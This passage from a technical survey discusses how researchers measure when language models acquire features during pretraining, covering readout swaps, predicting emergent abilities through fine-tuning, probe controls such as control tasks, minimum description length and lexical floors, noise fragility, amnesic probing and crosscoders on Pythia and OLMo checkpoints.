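This orthogonal Procrustes alignment removes any rotation shared by the whole vocabulary and keeps the words' relative positions. If the final readout did better because it had learned a better arrangement of words, the gain should remain after alignment. Instead, accuracy fell to 56.6%, well below the accuracy of the step-1,000 readout alone.

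The gain therefore depends on the exact directions of the final readout, so the swap cannot show that a better arrangement of words would have fixed the early answers. The fall to 56.6% also doesn't show that the information was missing, since probes had already decoded it at step 512. The rotation is a compromise across about 50,000 rows, so it may fit the rows for "is" and "are" poorly. The swap does show that the final readout is not a neutral tool for inspecting early checkpoints, although researchers often use it as one in a method called the logit lens.

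Swaps give better evidence of a lagging readout for next-word prediction in general. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing each checkpoint's readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's loss by 1.50 nats on hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on those from step 512. A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. On a smaller sample, a later readout still worked best for these states after alignment.

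Most of that gain comes from languages that are rare in Pythia's training text. English makes up about 97% of that text but only 2.3% of the test predictions. On English, the best swap lowered the loss by 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout raised the step-256 loss by 0.73 nats. By this measure, the readout lags only slightly in English, the language in which most people would test Pythia.

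### When the readout takes shape

He and colleagues also followed the readout itself. They fitted one set of directions to every word's row at 32 checkpoints, adapting a method that Ge and colleagues had used on hidden states. Each row is approximately a sum of a few of these directions:

$$\hat x_v^{(t)}=\sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)}D_f^{(t)}+b^{(t)}$$

Here *D_f* is a direction that can turn, grow or shrink during training, *a_v,f* is how much of it word *v* uses, and *b* is an offset. The team combined six measures of how much these directions change between checkpoints. In all three Pythia models they studied, the combined score stood out most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through pretraining. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak was not clearly above chance.

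The rows come to reflect word meaning at around the same time. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, linear probes on the rows could identify all 35 tested word categories, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000. Median accuracy rose from 50% at step 0 to 87% at the end of training.

A few directions are enough to choose between "is" and "are". The team applied an approximation of the final readout to the 1-billion-parameter model's hidden states at step 1,000. Removing eight of the approximation's 24,576 directions cut accuracy from 90.0% to 48.7%, and keeping only those eight gave 93.8%. Removing the same eight directions from the hidden states took away at most 1% of their length but lowered the accuracy of the model's own step-1,000 readout from 78.1% to 50.0%, so the model was already using information about subject number at that step.

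### Making the readout learn faster

The swaps do not show what determines how quickly the readout develops. To find out, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, all from the same starting weights. Three of the runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates.

| Readout's learning rate | Loss at step 128, compared with normal (nats) | Gap between probe and answers closed by | Final loss (nats) |
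|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | +0.88 | Step 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 0 | Step 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | −1.20 | Step 1,024 | 3.37 |

The gap at steps 256 and 512 was larger when the readout learned more slowly. The gap had closed by the same checkpoint in the normal and fast runs, so the only measured difference between those two was its size. In a fourth run, the researchers halved the warmup, the opening period in which updates grow to full size, but this did not change when the readout's features developed.

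The experiment shows that a training setting can change when an ability appears in the outputs while hardly affecting the finished model. Anyone comparing two training recipes at an early checkpoint could therefore judge one to be better only because its readout develops faster.

These runs do not show that the same thing happened with subject number in the larger models. Their probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next word belonged to, and the model's answer was the class of the word it predicted. Each setting had only one run. The readout makes up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, so its learning rate may matter more here. Because the readout trains together with the rest of the model, raising its learning rate also changes the hidden states.

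A slow readout is a poor explanation for the MNLI results. OLMo's few-shot score stayed flat for hundreds of thousands of steps, but soon after Pythia's first thousand steps, its hidden states work best with the readout from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one. A prompt that fails to connect what the model has learned with the label words could keep a score flat for much longer than a slow readout could.

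### Predicting later answers from fine-tuned checkpoints

If fine-tuning brings out progress that few-shot prompting misses, fine-tuned scores should help predict when few-shot scores will start to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. The tests used CoLA (the acceptability task) and three question-answering benchmarks: MMLU, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). With few-shot prompting, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near chance on all four throughout pretraining, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models rose above chance before their pretraining ended.

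The team arranged checkpoints by pretraining loss, *L*, because models of different sizes got similar task scores at the same loss. They described each task score as flat until the loss falls below some value *E*, and rising in a straight line after that:

$$\text{score}=A\cdot\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

Fine-tuning moved *E* to a higher loss, so weaker checkpoints could do the task. With more fine-tuning examples, *D*, it moved further:

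$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

To predict few-shot results, the team fitted this curve to the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and then set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt. If *k* = 0.05, α = 1 and *C* = 1.8, scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.11 with 500 examples and at 1.88 with a five-example prompt.

| Task | Predicted loss at the start of the few-shot rise | Actual loss | Compute needed for the rise, as a multiple of what the prediction needed |
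|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 |

Snell and colleagues count a prediction as successful if its error is within 0.1 nats. This margin is generous because the training losses of the LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters differ by only 0.075. The predictions can also depend heavily on which fine-tuning examples are sampled. The team used two random samples of the fine-tuning data at each size. For CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.003 with both samples, 0.035 with only the second and 1.557 with only the first.

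For CoLA, fine-tuning on all the training examples worked at every checkpoint tested, including one after 10 billion tokens. Few-shot prompting failed on the same model even after a trillion tokens. The measured onset of "acceptability" in this model could therefore differ by a factor of at least 100 depending on the test.

### Does fine-tuning reveal the feature or teach it?

A successful forecast doesn't show that the early checkpoints already had the ability. Fine-tuning might reveal features that prompting fails to use, or it might teach the model something it would otherwise have learned later in pretraining. Either could produce a regular relationship between the two onsets. Snell and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it.

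Models learn some things during fine-tuning that have little to do with the task. Checkpoints that can't yet do a task still score slightly higher after fine-tuning, which the team attributes mainly to learning things like how common each answer is. On GSM8K, always giving the most frequent answer in the training set scores 2.6%. Sun and Dredze found that their early checkpoints did well after fine-tuning only if the test prompt had the same format as the training examples, so those checkpoints had partly learned the format.

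Limiting what training can change is one way to separate the two explanations. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short prefix of vectors placed before each question. This improved checkpoints that could already do the task but did not help weaker ones begin to do it. Using five examples in the prompt instead of none did not change the onset either. LoRA, which does change the model, moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1, the smallest correction it allows.

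The trained prefix was not enough to produce the ability, so the model may have needed more than the right cue. But a rank-1 correction to a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, which suggests that the model needed only a small change. This does not prove that the feature was already there, because small corrections to many matrices can add up to a new feature.

The labels of 6,000 MNLI examples contain at most 6,000 × log₂ 3, or about 9,500 bits, which is just over a kilobyte. That could be enough to select among features the model already has, but it seems very little for learning how sentences relate to each other. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal framework for distinguishing teaching new abilities from bringing out existing ones. The onset in the OpenLLaMA experiments, however, kept moving earlier as the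 number of examples grew, which is evidence for teaching. If fine-tuning only had to reveal a finished ability, one would expect the onset to stop moving once there were enough examples to specify the task.

Fine-tuning a much earlier checkpoint on the same examples shows how much a model can learn from those examples alone. At step 1,000, fine-tuning raised scores on Sun and Dredze's second group of tasks by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 29.0 at the end of pretraining. Most of the final gain must therefore depend on pretraining, which could have either supplied the features or made the model quicker to learn them.

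If pretraining has already built the features a task needs, fine-tuning on one dataset should also help on other datasets for the same task. Fine-tuning the OLMo checkpoints on MNLI improved their results on two other datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning them on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, worsened their results on two other paraphrase datasets, QQP and STS-B. The MNLI result is consistent with fine-tuning having connected a general feature with the label words, while the PAWS result suggests that the model learned something specific to PAWS. The STS-B result is hard to interpret because, before fine-tuning, the final checkpoint scored 96.4% on STS-B but only 55.8% on PAWS. The high score may reflect a preference for one label rather than skill at recognising paraphrases.

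A more direct test for MNLI would train only the readout rows of the three label words at each checkpoint, which amounts to a linear probe on the last hidden state. If later checkpoints scored higher, their hidden states must represent the relation between the sentences more clearly. If these scores stayed flat and only the scores after full fine-tuning improved, the later checkpoints would more likely be better at learning the task, although a linear probe could miss a feature that the model represents nonlinearly.

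## Does an accurate probe show that pretraining built the feature?

An accurate probe does not by itself show that pretraining built the feature. In the pilot study by Liu and colleagues, neural-network probes sometimes came close to the top score even on an untrained RoBERTa. A probe can learn the task from its own labelled examples by memorising which class individual words go with. An untrained network also passes on much of the information in its input, and these effects often occur together. For example, if random hidden states differ for "superb" and "dull", a probe needs only a few labelled reviews to learn which word is favourable.

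### What an untrained network passes on

An untrained transformer gives each word its own random vector, and each layer only adds to what it receives, so the final hidden state at each position still carries the identity of its word. Untrained attention also spreads its weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the last token's hidden state contains an approximate average of the words before it. With enough labelled texts, a linear probe can learn which words go with each class.

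The simplest control subtracts the untrained baseline. If *A(t)* is the probe's accuracy at step *t*, then

$$\text{gain}(t)=A(t)-A(0)$$

For Pythia and the early OLMo 2 series, this costs only one more run of the probe, with the same examples and settings.

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "untrained". In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, an older model with two LSTM layers on top of word vectors. Their baseline had random LSTM layers but kept ELMo's trained word vectors. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 96.3% on this baseline, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The gains of 0.9 and 0.3 points measure only what the LSTM layers learned. At Pythia's step 0, the word vectors are random too, so a gain over that baseline also includes what they learned and will usually be larger.

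### Random labels as a control

By accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang devised a second control that changes this picture. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "quickly" as a noun. Nothing about the language predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

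$$S=A_{\text{task}}-A_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags. Shrinking it to ten units lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

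The linear probe's selectivity also differs between layers, from 20.6 on the untrained baseline to 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, yet the probe tags real parts of speech slightly better there. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must be relying on something the layer learned.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that this control may be a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language, because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe. Hidden states that clearly identify words make random tags easier for any probe. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective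 of the probes compared, although the study's other tests suggested otherwise.

Selectivity can rise across checkpoints because the model has started to represent the property or because word identity has become harder to recover. Plotting task accuracy and control-task accuracy separately shows which happened.

Most classification tasks have one label per text, and whole texts rarely recur, so the random labels have to depend on something that does recur. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use selectivity to measure decodability at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For a task where the probe predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural, they base the random labels on the last word before the verb.

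### What the words alone can do

Subtracting the lexical floor, here the accuracy of a classifier trained on word counts, shows how much the hidden states add:

$$\text{lift}(t)=A(t)-A_{\text{words}}$$

Even a very small part of the text can set a high floor for probe accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' verb task, a classifier that uses only the last word before the verb is 84.7% accurate, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common answer. Their sentences all have a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", so a singular last word probably often signals a plural verb. The probe on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model rises to 93% after about 1,000 steps. If we used 80% as the threshold for when the model learned agreement, we would pick a checkpoint where the last word could explain the probe's whole score.

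### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of help from their training labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that help. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block, of *t*₁ labels from *K* classes, each label costs log₂ *K* bits. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels so far, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. The total is the online code length:

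$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here θ*ᵢ* stands for the probe's weights after training on the first *tᵢ* labels. The following example uses two invented checkpoints and 80 reviews, each belonging to one of two classes. For simplicity, the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

| Labels sent | Probability at checkpoint A | Cost (bits) | Probability at checkpoint B | Cost (bits) |
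|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 19.2 | | 37.7 |

The probes do equally well by the end, but encoding the labels takes almost twice as many bits at checkpoint B because the probe needed more examples to learn the pattern.

Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

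$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[C(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, where α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance and β is the distribution after training. The second term is the average over β of *C*(θ), the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe with weights θ. In their experiments the two codes gave similar results, and the online code is easier to compute because it uses an ordinary probe.

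They tested ELMo's first layer against a version with random weights above the word vectors:

| Task and measure | Word vectors only | Untrained layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, accuracy (%) | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Part of speech, online code (kilobits) | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Coreference, accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Coreference, online code (kilobits) | 60 | 65 | 51 |

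On parts of speech, training adds only 2.1 points of accuracy but shortens the code by a third. Compared with the word vectors, the trained layer saves 270 kilobits, and even the untrained layer saves 168. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the untrained layer is slightly more accurate than the word vectors but has a longer code, so the probe needed more information to reach that accuracy.

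Code length also distinguished real tags from random ones better than accuracy did. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe scored higher on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones took 173. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In a checkpoint study, the code could keep getting shorter after accuracy has levelled off. But code length doesn't replace the lexical floor, because a task that is easy from the words alone will also have a short code.

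### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection to probing. A model computes its hidden state from the sentence by a fixed calculation, so the hidden state cannot contain information about the label that the sentence lacks. For a label *Y*, a sentence *X* and the hidden state *hₜ(X)* at step *t*,

$$I\big(Y;h_t(X)\big)\le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. If every sentence gets a different hidden state, the two sides are equal, even at step 0. Pretraining then adds no information about the label at all, and a probe that could extract everything would produce a flat curve. The pilot with neural-network probes on untrained RoBERTa fits this prediction.

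Liu and colleagues accept the argument but reply that it ignores how the hidden states arrange the information. By "knowledge" they mean information that a simple classifier can extract. Consider an early checkpoint whose hidden states contain two numbers, one for the adjective and one for whether the sentence has "not":

| Sentence | Adjective | Negation | Product | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
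| The ending was clever | +1 | +1 | +1 | Favourable |
| The ending was clumsy | −1 | +1 | −1 | Hostile |
| The ending was not clever | +1 | −1 | −1 | Hostile |
| The ending was not clumsy | −1 | −1 | +1 | Favourable |

The two numbers determine the sentiment, but a linear classifier that uses them gets at most three of the four sentences right, and so does a classifier that counts words. If a later checkpoint also computes their product, a linear probe gets all four right. The product adds no information, but computing it is a step that the linear probe could not do.

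Liu and colleagues add that powerful probes cannot explain why RoBERTa's fine-tuned scores improve during pretraining. Ease of extraction could explain it, because fine-tuning on limited examples works better when features are already in a usable form.

This reply makes "learned" depend on the choice of probe. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's representations to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. A neural network got 92.3% and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0%. The gap may mean that ELMo represents some of that structure nonlinearly. But the network scored even higher on the random version of the task (93.0%), so its advantage may come from memorising.

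### Two comparisons with untrained models

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested whether models learn who did what to whom. They pretrained four small models on Wikipedia text, then trained two linear outputs to mark the start and end of the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?". F1 measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer. The main experiment kept the transformer layers fixed but let the word vectors change. A stricter version let only one of these vectors change, the one for the separator between question and sentence.

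| Parameters, without word vectors | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable word vectors, pretrained layers (F1, %) | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Trainable word vectors, untrained layers | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Fixed word vectors, pretrained model | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Fixed word vectors, untrained baseline | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |

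With trainable word vectors, pretraining seems to contribute 12 to 19 points. With fixed ones, it contributes 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and nothing measurable in the two smaller ones, so most of the original gain depended on further learning. The pretrained layers were a better starting point for that learning, much as in fine-tuning, but the semantic roles were mostly not in a form that a linear classifier could extract. The stricter test may underestimate the small models, because Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that too little information about the task can pass through a single trainable vector.

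They also probed each layer at every fifth epoch of pretraining. Scores levelled off within 10 to 20 epochs, with the transformer layers about 10 points above the word vectors. That lead doesn't show how much the layers learned, because untrained layers also outscored word vectors on most of Voita and Titov's tasks.

In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), Liang, Cheng and Wajid compared eight pretrained models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, with untrained copies. The texts were lists of shapes and coordinates from engineering drawings. A linear probe had to identify the relation between two shapes, such as "parallel" or "tangent", or say whether the drawing as a whole had too few constraints, too many or the right number. The scores are F1 averaged over classes:

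| Classifier | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear, on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Decision trees, on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe, pretrained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Compared with the untrained models, pretraining raises probe scores by 0.17 to 0.22 on relations but only 0.04 to 0.05 on the status of the drawing. Looking only at the pretrained models, one would conclude that pretraining teaches both distinctions about equally well. The decision trees illustrate Pimentel and colleagues' point, since they do about as well on relations as the pretrained models' probes. The input therefore already contains the information, and pretraining mainly makes it available to a linear classifier.

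The measured gain on relations may be slightly too large, because Liang and colleagues evaluated both the pretrained and untrained versions at the layer where the pretrained one did best on relations. They also tested only one untrained copy of each architecture.

Their other control was less informative. They trained probes on randomly shuffled labels and subtracted the result, which lowered the scores by about 0.12, the score expected from guessing. Shuffled labels have no pattern that could carry over to new drawings, so unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one can't detect word-level shortcuts.

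### Moral words and moral meaning in OLMo 2

Reblitz-Richardson applied these ideas to the 37 early OLMo 2 checkpoints, which end at step 36,000. He tracked four distinctions, using 200 to 240 sentence pairs for each, and set the onset threshold at 70% accuracy, averaged over the layers.

| Distinction | Example of a contrast | Lexical floor (%) | Onset (step) | Accuracy at onset (%) | Accuracy at step 36,000 (%) |
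|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 86 | 1,000 | 76.0 | 96.0 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 80 | 2,000 | 79.0 | 97.6 |
| Moral meaning in context | lied to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother | 63 | 5,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59 | 6,000 | 71.7 | 77.4 |

The onsets for moral vocabulary, sentiment, moral meaning and grammar come in exactly the order of their lexical floors, with the distinctions that are easiest to draw from the words alone appearing first. The order therefore doesn't establish that the model learns these features in that sequence. Reblitz-Richardson notes this match and doesn't rely on the order as evidence of when the model learns to combine words.

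The 70% threshold is also below two of the floors. A classifier that only counts words, with no language model, would pass it on moral words and sentiment. At its onset, the probe for moral words is still ten points worse than that classifier. The probe can do worse because averaging over all the tokens of a sentence, and then over the layers, dilutes the effect of the one word that differs.

A threshold relative to the floor would change the order. Suppose onset required a score ten points above the floor, the margin that the study sets for its pairs about moral meaning. Syntax would need 69%, which it reached by step 6,000 at the latest, and moral meaning would need 73%, which it reached only after step 5,000. Moral words would need 96%, which the probe barely reached by the end, so they would move from first to last. That order is no more trustworthy, because a high floor leaves little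 room for the score to rise.

### Testing transfer to new constructions

A transfer test gives better evidence. The pairs about moral meaning use four constructions, which vary the motive for an action, its target, its consequence or the role of someone involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, where the contrasting words are mostly different. At the end of OLMo 2's pretraining, the probe scored 84.8% on average, while a word-counting classifier scored 59.8%. The probe scored only slightly higher on familiar constructions, at 85.8%.

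This rules out a probe that has only memorised words like "protect" and "humiliate". It is weaker evidence for the study's conclusion that the model works out moral meaning from context. Hidden states could represent "safe", "welcome" and "innocent" as similar because they are all pleasant words, and a probe could use that similarity to transfer. The word-count baseline could not, because word counts don't represent any words as similar. The pairs about targets are some evidence against this explanation. In "gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry stranger", "hungry" marks the moral act, though it is a less pleasant word than its counterpart "wealthy", and transfer was at least 80% for every construction. A fairer baseline would run the same test on GloVe vectors, which represent similar words as similar but ignore context. Liu and colleagues included such a baseline in the RoBERTa study.

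The transfer test also gives an earlier onset. Transfer accuracy was 55% at step 0, 67% at step 2,000, above 70% by step 3,000 and about 82% from step 9,000. It crossed the 70% threshold roughly 2,000 steps before the ordinary probe did, even though transfer is the harder test. This is probably because the ordinary probe's accuracy is averaged over layers, which delays its onset, while the transfer score seems to come from the best layer. The feature is most decodable in layers 8 to 10.

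### Adding noise after accuracy levels off

Accuracy on moral words hardly changes after step 4,000, which leaves almost nine-tenths of the measured period with a flat curve. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a measure called fragility to detect later changes. After training a probe *f_ℓ* on layer ℓ, the researcher adds random noise to the test hidden states and finds the smallest amount that pushes accuracy below 60%:

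$$\sigma_\ell^*=\min\{\sigma: A(f_\ell,\,h_\ell+\varepsilon)<0.6\},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The study tests seven noise levels σ, from 0.1 to 100. A low critical noise σ\* means that the two classes lie close to the probe's boundary or that only a few directions separate them. Averaged over layers, the critical noise for moral words fell by about three-quarters after accuracy levelled off, so the representation may have become more brittle.

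Most of this turned out to come from the size of the hidden states. If a model doubled all its hidden states, a probe with half the weights would make the same predictions but tolerate twice as much noise. In OLMo 2, the typical size of the numbers grows about eightfold from the early to the late layers. Reblitz-Richardson therefore divided each layer's hidden states by their root mean square,

$$r_\ell=\sqrt{\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}h_{ij}^2}$$

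for *n* texts and *d* numbers per hidden state, and retrained the probes.

| Moral words | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| Critical noise, original | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Critical noise, corrected for size | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The correction removes the later decline and most of the difference between layers. Without it, the late layers tolerated seven times as much noise as the early ones at step 36,000; with it, the ratio stayed near two throughout training.

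Comparisons between checkpoints at a fixed layer also appear to need the correction, although Reblitz-Richardson still considers the original measure safe for them. In the same study, the original critical noise fell in the early, middle and late layers between steps 10,000 and 36,000, and the correction removed the overall decline. The hidden states must therefore have shrunk within layers during training.

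Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint with LoRA on fables, on Darwin's writing or on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% in all three cases, but the critical noise, using a finer, size-corrected estimate, was 1.37 after the repeated statements, compared with 1.75 after the fables and 1.87 after Darwin. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the repeated statements and the fables only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91), and each text had a single training run.

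### Decodable or used?

A feature can pass all these controls and still play no part in the model's predictions. Pretraining might produce it as a by-product of something else. To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the hidden states of BERT and measure how well the model then predicts words. If a unit vector *u* is the direction that a probe uses, they can remove it by

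$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

A new probe may find the property in another direction, so the procedure repeats until probes fail. Removing many directions could damage the model whatever they represent. The effect that matters is therefore the drop beyond that from removing an equal number of random directions:

$$\text{effect}=P(h_{\text{random removed}})-P(h_{\text{property removed}})$$

where *P* is the accuracy of word prediction. Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the property to predict words. The full method, as *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets it out, also checks whether explicitly adding the property back restores performance. That study tries two alternative removal methods, which should remove the property more precisely.

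When He and colleagues removed eight directions from Pythia at one early checkpoint, its accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" fell to chance, which showed that the model was using the feature by then. Running the same test at every checkpoint would show when a model starts to use a feature, which could be later than when a probe can first decode it.

A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. In the semantic-role study, Griffiths and Musolesi identified neurons that respond to the person or thing performing an action, and switched them off in frozen Pythia models fitted with an output trained on the questions. F1 on questions about the performer fell by 8.3 points in the 70-million-parameter model and 1.5 points in the 160-million one, but did not fall in the 410-million one. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect at any size. The largest model may rely on the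 same information just as much but spread it over other neurons. The score also depends on what the trained output uses, which may differ from what the model uses to predict the next word.

Adding a feature can also fail to control a model's answers. In three of their models, Liang and colleagues shifted the hidden states of unrelated shapes along a single direction, towards the average for parallel ones. The models then answered "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, no more reliably than after shifts in random directions, even though a linear probe could identify the relations well in all three.

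## What changes inside the model while the curve rises and after it flattens?

While the score on a grammatical task rises, features that detect whole classes of words replace features that detect particular words. The model keeps changing after the score levels off. Some features fade and others take their place, the directions that represent features rotate, and probes work best at different layers than before.

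A curve with one score per checkpoint doesn't show what changes inside the model. Suppose linear probes for hostile reviews, fitted separately at steps 10,000 and 100,000, both score 90%. The model may have kept the same feature throughout, or kept it but changed its direction. It may also have first detected words such as "dull" and later detected disapproval in any wording. Comparing the probes' directions can't distinguish the last two cases, because the direction changes in both. Researchers also need to know which texts activate the feature at each checkpoint.

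### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds features without labels. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each hidden state *h(x)* from a few of them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Wh(x)+b\big),\qquad \hat h(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+c$$

*d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, and *f_i(x)* is its activation, or how much of it the text contains. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error and also penalises activations, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "plural nouns".

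Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint produces separate dictionaries, and feature 12 in one need not correspond to feature 12 in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of activations for all the checkpoints, with a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint *t*:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_t h_t(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat h_t(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_{t,i}+c_t$$

The function σ is ReLU or a variant of it. The loss is

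$$\sum_t\lVert h_t(x)-\hat h_t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_{t,i}\rVert$$

If feature *i* is absent at checkpoint *t*, training shrinks its direction there, because a long direction would make the reconstruction less accurate and increase the penalty. The direction's length therefore indicates how strong the feature is at that checkpoint. For example, lengths of 0, 0.1 and 1.2 at three checkpoints would describe a feature that appeared late. The direction can also change between checkpoints and still represent the same feature, because the checkpoints share the feature's activations.

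### From word endings to classes of words

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models with about 1 billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints around the points where task accuracy or the hidden states changed most. In Pythia, accuracy on BLiMP's subject–verb agreement pairs rose from near chance after 128 million tokens (about step 64) to above 90% after 4 billion (about step 2,000), then stayed level until training ended after 286 billion tokens, by their count. A smaller jump after 1 billion tokens (about step 512) suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause.

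To measure what a feature contributes to the answer, they compare the probabilities of the wrong and right verbs after a prompt:

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{right}\mid x)$$

The feature's effect is the change in *m* when its activation goes to zero:

$$E_{t,i}=m_t(x\mid f_i=0)-m_t(x)$$

A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose the right verb. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the team estimated the effects with integrated gradients, which average the slope of *m* as the activation moves between zero and its actual value. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

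$$r_{t,i}=\frac{|E_{t,i}|}{\sum_s|E_{s,i}|}$$

These are some of the features they labelled in Pythia:

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
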